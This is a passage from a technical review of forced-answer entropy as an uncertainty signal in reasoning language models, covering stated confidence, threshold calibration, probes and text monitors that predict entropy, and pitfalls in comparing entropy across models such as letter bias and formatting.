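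However, entropy measured before any reasoning depends only on the question. It is the same for every trace on that question, so it can't distinguish right traces from wrong ones. At best it identifies hard questions, and it may do this poorly. In Zhao's pilot study, the share of five short continuations that agreed after the first step predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.547. Early forced answers can also have high entropy only because a calculation is incomplete, as in the half-finished sum.

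Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, examine when a fall in entropy should mean progress towards the right answer. For each step, let δ be the fall in the entropy of the model's answer distribution, and let

Δ = ln (probability of the right answer after the step / probability before it)

Their condition is that Δ is positive on average over the steps where δ is positive. Δ can still be negative at individual steps. If a model's probability for the correct answer B drops from 0.3 to 0.01 while its probability for A rises to 0.97, its entropy falls but Δ is −3.4. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that falling entropy does not guarantee a positive average Δ.

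In tests of sixteen models on four benchmarks, entropy and correctness were not reliably aligned in base models, which had only been trained to predict text. The alignment generally became stronger after training on worked solutions or with reinforcement learning, but could weaken again on questions too hard for the model. In models where the alignment was strong, right and wrong traces could be told apart well before the final answer. Cutting a trace at an intermediate point can therefore work, but its usefulness depends on the model and the questions.

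In *When Thinking Hurts*, entropy along the trace predicted correctness better than answer entropy did. But trace length did better still on the object questions, with an AUROC of 0.710 against 0.647 for trace entropy on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.70. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) warns that an effect of length can be mistaken for a signal about correctness in scores of this kind. *ThinkRouter* (2026) found the opposite pattern in most cases when models reasoned with blended tokens instead of ordinary words, with fewer low-confidence steps in traces that ended in wrong answers.

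A researcher could find the best point in the trace to measure forced-answer entropy by computing its AUROC at every tenth of the trace, first across all questions and then only between traces on the same question. If the overall AUROC is high but the within-question AUROC is close to 0.5, the entropy detects difficult questions rather than faulty reasoning.

### What stated confidence predicts

When token probabilities are unavailable, asking the model how confident it is is often the only option. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what these ratings predict. A model answered a question and then rated its confidence, either on a scale of ten labelled levels or from 0 to 100. A later prompt showed the model its answer and required it to either give that answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The earlier prompts did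 not mention this choice.

Kumaran also recorded the probabilities of the option letters and adjusted them by temperature scaling. In a model that doesn't reason, these are the forced-answer probabilities with an empty trace. Across four such models and two benchmarks, they predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. The AUROC for stated confidence was 0.53 to 0.65 when the models used labelled levels and 0.51 to 0.68 when they used numbers.

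Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Over 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and scale, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the later choice than for correctness. For the option probabilities, the two AUROCs did not reliably differ.

That gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 70%, the rating would predict the choice perfectly, however badly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the labelled ratings that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed the part of the option probabilities that the ratings could account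 for, the remainder still predicted correctness, at 0.69. However, the rating and the choice are both judgements the model makes about an answer it has already given, so they may be related for reasons that have little to do with a willingness to commit.

The results for four reasoning models were less favourable to option probabilities. Stated confidence again predicted the model's choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median gap of 0.16. But it also predicted correctness better than the option probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran had both measures. This fits the loss of signal in the option probabilities after reasoning. If a reasoning model states 60% confidence while its final entropy is near zero, there is no general reason to trust the entropy more.

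#### How much reasoning comes first

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, show that stated confidence also depends on how long the model reasons before giving it. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, 270 open-ended questions on facts and mathematics. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off or adding "Wait" to make it continue, then asked for an answer and a confidence percentage. For comparison, they computed semantic entropy from ten answers given without reasoning.

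| Method | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, facts | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 218 | 37% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On factual questions, longer reasoning improved the AUROC of stated confidence, though accuracy stayed about the same. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the overall AUROC reached 0.85. The reasoning seems to help by bringing up alternatives that the model can factor in when it gives a percentage.

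Podolak and Verma's results support the claim that the model doesn't state uncertainty information without reasoning. They conclude more broadly that it has no such information to report until it has explored its possible answers in text. But Kumaran's option probabilities predicted correctness without any reasoning, so a model can have some uncertainty information that its stated percentage misses.

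They also had GPT-4o-mini read the traces and predict the final answer from a list of candidates. The entropy of its predictions had an AUROC of 0.84, almost equal to that of the model's stated confidence. However, they had instructed GPT-4o-mini to add the correct answer when making the list. When a trace was wrong and had never mentioned the correct answer, this gave the list an extra option, which could raise the entropy on the questions the score was meant to flag.

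The table's semantic entropy result is hard to compare directly with the middle row because the two come from different sets of answers. Semantic entropy was used to detect errors in answers given without reasoning, 63% of which were wrong, while the answers in the middle row were more accurate. A fair test of entropy against stated confidence should measure both at the same prefix and judge them on the same answers. It should also compare the stated percentage with the probability of the top answer, because entropy is not on a percentage scale.

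### Whether the shape of the curve is a better guide

Zhao argues that the shape of the entropy curve predicts errors better than its level does. The curves come from short free continuations, so the claim may not hold for forced answers. In the pilot study, Zhao used several scores to choose which 73.7% of answers to keep.

| Rule for keeping answers | Accuracy of the answers kept | Average error rate over all cut-offs |
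|---|---|---|
| Entropy never rises | 68.8% | 0.311 |
| Low entropy at the last step | 65.2% | 0.313 |
| Short trace | 65.6% | 0.310 |
| High stated confidence | 62.4% | 0.368 |
| Random choice | 62.9% | 0.398 |

Shape does best in the middle column, where the cut-off is 73.7%. That cut-off suits the shape rule best because it equals the share of traces whose entropy never rose. Over all cut-offs, shape, final entropy and trace length perform almost equally well.

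The size of the effect is also uncertain. The comparison in the table comes entirely from the pilot, where answers were right 22 percentage points more often when the entropy never rose. With three other random seeds, the difference was between 5 and 14 points. The pilot's overall accuracy was 63%, but the same model scored about 90% on the full set of 1,319 problems from which Zhao drew the sample. Chance can't explain an accuracy gap that large, so something in the generation or marking must have changed.

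There is still some evidence linking rises in entropy to wrong answers. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 63.7% for traces with no rise to 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. Longer traces have more chances to show a rise, but in the pilot a weak correlation of 0.18 remained after Zhao controlled for length. Agreement between complete traces looks better for practical use. Selecting the same share of questions by agreement among three traces gave 70.6% accuracy, partly because the majority vote also corrected some answers, and used about 830 tokens per question instead of 1,500.

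### Calibrating entropy before using it to flag errors

Since the same entropy can go with very different accuracies, a threshold needs labelled questions from the task where it will be used:

1. **Fix the measurement.** Keep the model, suffix, position of the cut, list of answers and temperature the same throughout.
2. **Split by question.** Put all traces on one question in the same set, one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. Otherwise the test rewards recognising the question.
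3. **Measure accuracy at each level of entropy.** Mark the answer that users will receive. If that is the final answer and the entropy comes from an earlier cut, the forced answer may be a different one.
4. **Choose the threshold from the costs.** Check an answer when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of checking.
5. **Test on the remaining questions.** Report the share of errors caught and the accuracy of the unflagged answers, and compare them with trace length, stated confidence and agreement between a few traces.

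Suppose 1,000 labelled questions give these results:

| Entropy (nats) | Questions | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| 0.05–0.3 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 0.3–0.7 | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| Above 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 25% |

If missing an error is twice as bad as checking an answer, we should flag answers that are wrong more than half the time, which here are those with an entropy above 0.3. This flags 200 answers and catches 132 of the 332 errors. The remaining answers are 75% accurate, compared with 67% for the full set. If missing an error is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.05, and we catch 212 errors by checking 400 answers. Both thresholds miss the 120 errors in the lowest-entropy group. The AUROC from these four groups is about 0.71, similar to GLM's, so even at that AUROC, more than a third of the errors can have an entropy below 0.05.

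A group with accuracy near 80% needs about 250 questions for a margin of error of five percentage points. If accuracy doesn't fall steadily as entropy rises, the groups may be too small, or entropy may not track errors on this task.

Mixing tasks can make an entropy threshold unreliable. *When Thinking Hurts* tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on the two sets of pictures separately and then pooled them. Answer entropy had AUROCs of 0.492 and 0.662 on the separate sets, but 0.432 on the pooled set, which is worse than guessing. One threshold on entropy along the trace withheld a fifth of the model's clear answers on the object questions and nearly half on the other set. A threshold therefore has to be calibrated on labelled questions from the kind of task it will be used for, and recalibrated for each new version of the model.

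## Predicting the entropy without interrupting the model

Calibrating a threshold, like every other use of forced-answer entropy so far, starts with cutting traces and forcing answers. Another option is to estimate the entropy from the text of the prefix and the activations the model computed while writing it. In the benchmark task of Ivanova and colleagues, a method receives a prefix and has to predict the forced-answer entropy at that point.

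### Why predict a number we can measure

Forcing answers to multiple-choice questions already takes little compute, so predicting the entropy instead would save little. With the forecasting model EF-32B, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that a single pass through the model reproduced the distribution of sampled forced answers almost exactly (r = 0.982). The pass also gave probabilities for plausible answers that never appeared in 50 samples.

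Suppose a trace has 10,000 tokens in 300 sentences, and the suffix and closing tag take eight tokens. If the software reuses its work on the prefix, forcing an answer after every sentence means processing 2,400 extra tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole prefix each time would process about 1.5 million, so it would use much more compute than the measurement it replaces. A probe saves compute because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. This is useful for stopping a model early, as Boppana and colleagues did with a probe trained to predict the final answer. The savings would be larger for free-text answers, where each cut needs dozens of samples.

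Limited access to a model is a better reason to use a monitor than a probe. Forcing an answer requires a model that accepts an edited trace and returns log-probabilities, whereas a monitor needs only the text and could be used on an old trace from a model that no longer runs. Probes lack this advantage because anyone who can read a model's activations can almost certainly force an answer too.

Prediction could also help test whether a forced answer is only a guess provoked by the suffix. A probe uses activations from before the suffix is added. If it predicted the entropy well on unfamiliar kinds of questions, the model's internal state would already contain something closely related to the uncertainty that forcing measures. If a monitor predicted the entropy well, a reader could learn about that uncertainty from the text alone.

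The prefix always contains enough information to predict the entropy perfectly, because the model computes the forced answer from the prefix and a fixed suffix. By contrast, Ivanova and colleagues doubt that a single trace contains enough information to spot atypical answers. It is still an open question whether a method much simpler than running the model can predict the entropy from the prefix.

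A probe that beats a monitor may still be relying on the text. *Building better activation oracles* discusses this problem, called text inversion, in tools that answer questions about a model's activations. Such a tool reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and bases its answer on that text, as a reader could. One control is a second probe on the activations of another model given the same prefixes, as in Zur and colleagues' comparison with Gemma. If the second probe does equally well, the first has probably found nothing specific to the model that wrote the trace.

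### The data and the methods

Ivanova and colleagues built the main dataset from Qwen3-32B's traces on GPQA Diamond questions and a few spatial puzzles of their own. They then tested the methods on four other kinds of questions.

| Set | Questions | Readings | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 43 | 12,247 | |
| Validation | 10 | 2,871 | |
| Test, in distribution | 10 | 2,919 | |
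| MedMCQA (medicine) | 10 | 739 | 0.28 |
| BIG-Bench logical deduction | 10 | 778 | 0.45 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 10 | 687 | 0.03 |
| Blackmail scenarios | 2 | 869 | 0.37 |

The description of the last four sets does not match these counts. Ten questions with ten traces each and five cuts per trace would give 500 readings, but every set has more, and the blackmail set has only two questions. Anyone who reuses the data should count the traces and cuts first.

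No question appears in more than one of the first three sets. The researchers sorted the questions by mean entropy and assigned them to these sets in turn, so the in-distribution test has new questions whose entropies cover a range similar to that in training. Prefix length is little help because its correlation with entropy is close to zero.

They compared six methods:

- A linear probe predicts the entropy from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, normally at the last token of the prefix.
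- An attention probe reads the activations of nearly the whole prefix and learns which tokens to give more weight.
- A sparse-autoencoder (SAE) probe first uses a separately trained network to convert the activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. It takes each feature's highest value in the prefix and fits a regression on the most useful features.
- A word-frequency regression uses TF-IDF scores, which give a word more weight if it is common in one prefix but rare in the others.
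- A zero-shot monitor, GPT-5.2, reads the text with only a description of the task.
- A few-shot monitor, also GPT-5.2, sees a handful of labelled examples as well.

For each probe, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on the validation set.

### Results

The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a method that always predicts the mean of the test set. The last column gives the median over the four out-of-distribution sets.

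| Method | R² in distribution | Median R² out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| Zero-shot monitor | 0.25 | −1.64 |
| Few-shot monitor | 0.24 | −2.28 |
| Word-frequency regression | 0.15 | Negative |
| Linear probe | Negative | Negative |
| SAE probe | Negative | Negative |

The attention probe clearly did best on new questions of the kind used in training. It may have beaten the linear probe because a forced answer can depend on any part of the prefix, while the last token's activations may not summarise all of it. The linear probe may also have learned to recognise the 43 training questions. Zur and colleagues' linear probe had more success, but it predicted eventual answers and was tested on traces it had partly seen in training.

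On unfamiliar kinds of questions, every method had a negative median score across the four sets, but a method could still have had some success on as many as two of them. The median of four scores is the average of the middle two, so the attention probe's median of −0.88 could have come from scores of 0.20, 0.10, −1.86 and −5.

*When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, one of the benchmark's conference versions, makes the broader claim that methods trained on data for a specific task can do well, while monitors and off-the-shelf methods generalise poorly. But for entropy, the trained methods generalised poorly too.

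*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the later version for ICML 2026, adds human reviewers, monitors with optimised prompts and a language-model agent with access to interpretability tools. It reports that people and monitors often did no better than chance across the nine tasks, and that no single type of method was best. An ensemble that chose among the methods by their in-distribution scores beat the human reviewers out of distribution on six of seven tasks. The abstract gives no separate result for entropy. The seven tasks are probably what Ivanova and colleagues call their main classification tasks, which don't include entropy, so the new comparison is little evidence on whether people or agents can predict it.

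### What an R² of 0.42 could consist of

A method could reach an R² of 0.42 without tracking the model's progress through a trace. Suppose half the variance in entropy in the test set comes from differences between questions and half from changes within them. A method that perfectly predicted each question's average entropy, and gave that same number at every cut, would have an R² of 0.5. It could identify hard questions, but it couldn't help decide when to stop a trace. To tell whether the attention probe does more than this, we would need its correlation with entropy within individual traces.

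The choice of suffix also limits how well a predictor can be expected to do. In the comparison of five suffixes, the rankings of cuts under any two wordings had an average correlation of 0.62. Suppose the Pearson correlation is also 0.62, and each reading is the sum of a part common to all wordings and an unrelated part specific to one wording. The common part then accounts for 62% of the variance, so a method that predicted that part perfectly would have an R² of 0.62. By that standard, 0.42 is fairly good. The real limit is probably higher, because the comparison covered only changes along traces, and different wordings are likely to agree better about which questions are hard.

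### Why R² can be so far below zero

Ivanova and colleagues compute R² as

R² = 1 − MSE / variance

where MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions and the variance is that of the true entropies in the test set. There is no lower limit. The comparison is also with the test set's own mean, which a method has no way of knowing when it meets a new kind of question.

Suppose the true entropies in a set have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, and a method's predictions are all 0.25 nats too high. The method ranks every prefix correctly, but the mean squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625 and the variance of the true entropies is 0.1² = 0.01, so R² = 1 − 6.25 = −5.25. If the standard deviation were 0.5 nats, the same error would give an R² of 0.75.

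To separate the sources of error, let σ be the standard deviation of the true entropies and kσ that of the predictions. Let r be the correlation between the two, and let b be the average error. Then

R² = 2kr − k² − b²/σ²

The last term is the penalty for being too high or too low on average. It grows quickly when the true entropies vary little. These examples all use the set with a standard deviation of 0.1:

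| Predictions | Correlation r | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.25 nats too high | 1 | −5.25 |
| Right on average, but differences three times too large | 1 | −3 |
| Right average and spread, but unrelated to the true values | 0 | −1 |
| Always the true mean of the set | Undefined | 0 |

For a given r, the highest possible R² is r², which a method reaches when b is zero and k equals r. An R² of 0.42 therefore requires a correlation of at least 0.65, and the zero-shot monitor's 0.25 requires at least 0.5. Negative scores are much less informative about r. An R² of −0.88 could come from predictions that are in perfect order but all 1.37 standard deviations too high, or from predictions that have the right mean and 94% of the true spread but no relation to the true values.

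### Whether the scale failed or the signal did

Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the methods may detect a real signal of the model's confidence but convert it to the wrong scale. They call this a problem of calibration rather than representation, and note that mean entropy differs greatly between datasets.

RACE fits this explanation well. Entropy on a four-option question lies between 0 and 1.39 nats, so a set with a mean of 0.03, like RACE, cannot have a standard deviation above 0.20. If a probe trained on hard science questions predicted 0.3 nats on average for RACE, its R² would be at most −0.79, even if it ranked the prefixes perfectly. If the standard deviation of the true entropies were 0.1, R² would be at most −6.3. The linear probe's R² on RACE was below −4, but this doesn't show that it failed to rank the prefixes by entropy.

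RACE alone cannot account for the medians, however. The attention probe's median of −0.88 over four sets means that at least two of its scores were −0.88 or lower, so it scored that low on at least one of the other three sets, whose mean entropies range from 0.28 to 0.45. The zero-shot monitor likewise scored −1.64 or lower on at least one of those three.

Whether a simple shift could explain those scores depends on how much the entropies vary within each set, and Ivanova and colleagues report only the means. If the standard deviation on MedMCQA were 0.2 nats, predictions that were 0.27 nats too high would be enough to give an R² of −0.88, and an error of that size is plausible. If the standard deviation were 0.4 nats, the predictions would have to be 0.55 nats too high, averaging 0.83 nats when the true mean is 0.28. A shift that large is less plausible, so a loss of ranking ability would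 more likely be part of the explanation.

Training on a narrow range of entropies cannot fully explain the drop in R² out of distribution, because the zero-shot monitor's R² also fell, from 0.25 to −1.64. That monitor has no training data from which to learn the scale of GPQA's entropies. It may tend to predict moderate values, which happened to suit the GPQA questions. The few-shot monitor did even worse out of distribution, as we would expect if its examples led it to predict on the wrong scale.

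The benchmark's classification tasks show that a method can still rank examples well when its scores are no longer on the right scale. Ivanova and colleagues reported both AUROC, which depends only on ranking, and a score that depends on a threshold. In a task on sycophancy, AUROC fell less than the threshold score when the questions changed, and they attribute much of the loss to thresholds that did not transfer. In a task on whether the model would soon stop reasoning, every probe's AUROC stayed above 0.90 when it was tested on different kinds of questions from those it was trained on. But in a task on the confidence a model would later state, the attention probe's AUROC was only 0.6 out of distribution, so a better threshold could not have helped it much.

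The calibration explanation is therefore likely for RACE and possible for the other sets. Ivanova and colleagues published no ranking score for entropy, so we can't yet tell how much of the ranking ability remained.

### How to settle it

The simplest test is to compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and true entropies in each set, which depends only on their order and so isn't affected by a shift or stretch of the scale. A correlation near 0.6 on MedMCQA would support the calibration explanation, and one near zero would count against it. Researchers should also compute it within each question and each trace, for the reason given above about hard questions. On RACE, where most entropies are close to zero, they would do better to count only pairs of readings that differ by more than, say, 0.1 nats.

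A second test is to correct the scale using a few labelled examples from the new set. The researcher forces answers on a few questions, then finds the α and β that give the best fit for

true entropy ≈ α + β × predicted entropy

and computes R² on the remaining questions. With enough data, this brings R² up to about r². In the table of invented predictions, the first two rows would rise from −5.25 and −3 to 1, while the third would rise only from −1 to 0. Refitting therefore repairs a wrong scale but cannot create a signal.

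A researcher should compare the refitted predictions with a method that uses only the mean of the same labelled examples. Even useless predictions would improve to about zero once the researcher had estimated the new mean, so a rise from −0.88 to 0 would not be evidence of a signal. The labelled examples must come from different questions than the test readings. With ten questions, a researcher could fit on three, test on the other seven, and repeat with other choices of three. At ten traces per question and five cuts per trace, three questions need only 150 forced answers.

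If refitting fails, the researcher could train a new attention probe on the new kind of question. If that probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form this type of probe can use, but the form differs between kinds of questions. That would be a failure of representation in one sense, since the first probe had not found a general signal of uncertainty, but it would be more hopeful than if the new probe also failed.

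Ivanova and colleagues recommend methods that learn relative confidence instead of absolute confidence. This would be enough to find the most uncertain points in a trace. A rule that stops the model when the entropy is below 0.1 nats would still need forced answers from the new task to set the scale.

### How much ten questions can establish

The in-distribution test has 2,919 readings, but they come from ten questions, and readings on the same question tend to be alike. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent readings is the total number of readings divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readings per question and ρ is the correlation between readings on the same question. Here m is about 292, so the test set is equivalent to about 33 independent readings if ρ is 0.3, and about 20 if ρ is 0.5.

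The difference between the two monitors, 0.25 versus 0.24, is therefore meaningless. The attention probe's lead over them is larger but could still depend on a few questions. Because all the methods predicted the same readings, comparing their errors question by question would help. Chance alone would give the probe smaller errors than a monitor on at least nine of the ten questions about 1% of the time, and on at least six about 38% of the time.

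The out-of-distribution results cover only 32 questions and one model, Qwen3-32B. The blackmail set has the most readings but only two questions, so its mean of 0.37 nats could come from one question near 0.04 and another near 0.70. It still counts as much in the median as any other set. The results are good evidence that none of these methods, as trained, can be trusted to give entropies in nats for a new kind of question, but there are too few questions to show which method generalises best.

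Adding more questions would improve the training data more than cutting the same traces at more points. Taking 30 readings from each of 400 questions would give 12,000 readings, about as many as the present training set has from 43 questions. The questions should also be of several kinds. To predict whether the model would soon stop reasoning, Ivanova and colleagues trained methods on two sets of 46,160 examples. One set contained mathematics and logic puzzles, and the other mixed chemistry, ethical dilemmas, reading comprehension and other reasoning problems. The SAE probe and the word-frequency method did better after training on the mixture, even though the test used mathematics puzzles.

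## Comparing entropy across models and tasks

A gap in average forced-answer entropy between two models can have causes other than a difference in certainty. Suppose the average is 0.7 nats for model X and 0.4 nats for model Y. X's average could be higher because X had more options to choose from, because training left its probabilities flatter, because Y tends to choose the letter A, or because more of X's measurements came from hard questions. The suffix, the outside mass and the number of samples can also create a gap, as earlier sections explained.

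### The number of options

The same entropy can look high or low depending on the number of options, K. The right scale depends on what we want to know.

| What we want to know | Scale | 0.7 nats, four options | 0.7 nats, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many answers are still plausible | exp(H) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| How close the model is to a blind guess | H / ln K | 50% | 30% |
| How far the model has narrowed the options | ln K − H | 0.69 nats | 1.60 nats |

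A model with these readings has the same number of plausible answers left on both tasks, but it has ruled out more options on the ten-option task. For deciding whether to stop the model and use its answer, the probability of the top option is more useful than any of the three.

K can also vary within a benchmark. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* took 700 questions from MMLU-Pro, and only 82% of them had all ten options. Each question's entropy needs to be divided by ln K for its own K, because dividing every entropy by ln 10 would count an even guess among four options as 60% of the maximum instead of 100%.

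All three scales rank two models the same way on a single question, but they can rank them differently when averaged over several questions. Suppose model X has an entropy of 0.7 nats on each of two questions, while model Y has 0 nats on one and 1.3 nats on the other. Y has the lower average entropy (0.65 nats, compared with 0.7) but the higher average number of effective options (2.3, compared with 2.0). Researchers should therefore choose a scale before they see the results.

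### Sharper probabilities with the same preferences

Two models can rank the options identically but differ in entropy because one favours the top option more strongly. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, its entropy is 1.09 nats. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.857, 0.095, 0.024 and 0.024, which keeps the ranking but roughly halves the entropy to 0.53 nats.

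Sharpening can also reverse which of two distributions has the higher entropy. An even split between two options has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a distribution of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has 0.94. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing them leaves the even split at 0.69 nats but lowers the other distribution to 0.28. So we cannot correct for sharpness by multiplying one model's entropies by a constant.

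Post-training (the training that follows the initial text prediction stage) often makes answer probabilities sharper. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the option letters. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and the expected calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 2.7 points to the error.

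We can work out roughly what this means for entropy. The base version of Qwen3 4B was right 67.7% of the time with a calibration error of 4.3 points, so the average probability of its top answer was at most 72%. The tuned version with the chat template was right 73.0% of the time with an error of 24.2 points. If overconfidence accounts for all of that error, the average was about 97%. On a four-option question with the remainder spread evenly, a top probability of 0.72 means 0.90 nats and 0.97 means 0.17. Accuracy rose by only five points. (This calculation assumes that the errors refer to the top answer. Their size suggests so, although the paper describes using all four options.)

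The effect depends on the kind of post-training:

- *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) found much worse calibration of the A–D probabilities after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. A higher temperature setting during training more than reversed the damage.
- Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, a common way to train reasoning models, makes models overconfident when they are wrong.
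- *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the same Qwen3 model in three ways and found that supervised training could restore calibration that earlier reinforcement learning had damaged.
- *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured whole outputs instead of forced answers. Post-training typically cut the effective number of next tokens by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a reply from about 12 to 1.2 in some cases.

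A post-trained model may have lower entropy because of its training method rather than better knowledge of the answer. Researchers can check this by using temperature scaling to fit a temperature for each model on labelled questions, then comparing the entropies again.

This correction has limits. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) fitted a separate temperature for each type of question and found that these temperatures did not always transfer to another test set. Temperature can only flatten or sharpen the model's existing preferences, as *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out, so it cannot change the order of the options. Once both models are calibrated, each model's average probability for its top answer equals its accuracy, so comparing their entropies will largely repeat the comparison of their accuracies. The uncorrected entropy is the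 relevant measure for claims about how a deployed model behaves when interrupted.

### Preference for particular letters

A preference for a letter can raise or lower the entropy, depending on where the option the model thinks most likely is listed. Suppose a model's knowledge alone would give one option a probability of 0.6 and the other three 0.133 each, but a preference for the letter A triples the odds of whichever option is listed there. The entropy falls if the 0.6 option is listed as A and rises if one of the others is.

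| Position of the favoured option | Its probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with no letter preference | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| B, C or D | 0.47 | 1.19 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. A model with no letter preference would look more or less certain than this one, depending on the order of the options.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured preferences for certain option letters in 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared at every letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changed between rotations. The positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions were spread across the letters. The product of the two is the unevenness of all the answers. A model with a flip rate of 40% and a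 skew of 0.05 has a product of 0.02, and so does a model with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.20, although the first is often undecided and the second strongly prefers certain letters.

Less accurate models had higher flip rates (a rank correlation of −0.95 across models and benchmarks). Within a benchmark, flips were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities. A letter preference therefore changes the answer most easily when entropy is high.

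The preferred letter also differs between models. In *MORABLES* (2025), Llama 3.3 seemed to favour the second option and DeepSeek V3 chose the last option less often, while GPT-4o showed little or no preference. Some preferences appear only on hard questions. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose fairly evenly among the letters on easy tasks but picked A nearly three times as often as expected on hard ones. Such a model's entropy could stay low on hard questions because it defaults to one letter.

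#### Removing the preference

Ok and colleagues compared two corrections. One estimates the model's general preference for each letter from a few questions and divides it out. The other asks the question with the options in normal and reversed order and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. Without correction, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 percentage points depending on which letter held all the correct answers. Dividing out the preference reduced this to 9.6 points, multiplying to 8.2, and doing both to 5.3. Of the two corrections, only multiplying made answers flip much less often, partly because the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by 2.8.

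Multiplying the probabilities from different option orders sharpens the distribution, so it is safe for choosing an answer but not for measuring entropy. If a model gives the options 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in both orders, the products are the squares of these numbers, and the entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.53 nats even though the two distributions are identical. Taking the square root of each product before rescaling avoids this. With all four rotations, we would take the fourth root, which completely removes the invented preference in the table and gives 1.11 nats.

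Reordering the answer options is harder partway through a trace. If the model has already written that option B fits the clues, that sentence becomes false when the option gets a different letter. The researcher therefore has to either generate new traces for each order and compare averages, or apply the correction only to cuts before any option letter appears.

### Five models under one protocol

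Ballon and colleagues tested five models with the same questions, options and cut positions. Three were Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the other two were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The questions were all 198 in GPQA Diamond and 12,032 in MMLU-Pro. Each model wrote its own traces in three independent runs. The researchers read the letter probabilities at each tenth of the trace, before any sampling settings took effect.

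These are the results for MMLU-Pro. The last two columns refer to the complete trace and do not use rescaled probabilities.

| Model | Right with no reasoning | Right with full trace | Probability of chosen letter | Outside mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.4% | 69.7% | 93.8% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 61.1% | 73.6% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4% | 76.6% | 97.5% | 1.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 74.6% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
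| gpt-oss-120b | 46.4% | 79.4% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Accuracy generally rose along the trace on both benchmarks, most steeply after the 60% mark. So did the probability of the model's eventual answer, which Ballon and colleagues call decision commitment. However, 7–11% of answers on GPQA Diamond and 4–5% on MMLU-Pro were right with no reasoning and wrong with the full trace.

The models became more confident in both right and wrong answers. Before the end of the trace, they gave right answers 5 to 15 percentage points more probability than wrong ones on GPQA Diamond, and 10 to 30 points more on MMLU-Pro. At the end, this gap shrank towards zero in every model except Qwen3-8B. With the full trace, gpt-oss-120b gave its chosen letter a probability of almost 100% on GPQA Diamond, but 27% of its answers were wrong. Final entropies are so close to zero in most of these models that we would learn very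 little from ranking the models by final entropy.

#### How formatting made one model look uncertain

Qwen3-8B looks like an exception, with a final probability of only 73.6%, because about a quarter of its probability fell outside the option letters. Dividing 73.6 by the 74.5% that fell on letters gives 98.8%. The same calculation for Qwen3-4B, 93.8 divided by 94.9, also gives 98.8%. So the apparent difference in certainty between the two models comes almost entirely from probability outside the option letters.

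The cause was that Qwen3-8B used a typesetting command to put its answer in a box in 27% of its traces, although the instructions asked for a single letter. A was the most probable letter in 68% of these traces on MMLU-Pro and 82% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 11% and 17% of the other traces. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 33.6% with the box and 71.6% without it.

The model was probably about to open a box, so the letters had very little probability and their order meant little. The preference for A may also come partly from the software. If none of the letters is among the returned tokens and a program sets all their probabilities to zero, many programs will break the tie by picking the first item, A. In either case, adding the start of the box to the suffix and reading the next token would probably recover the intended answer.

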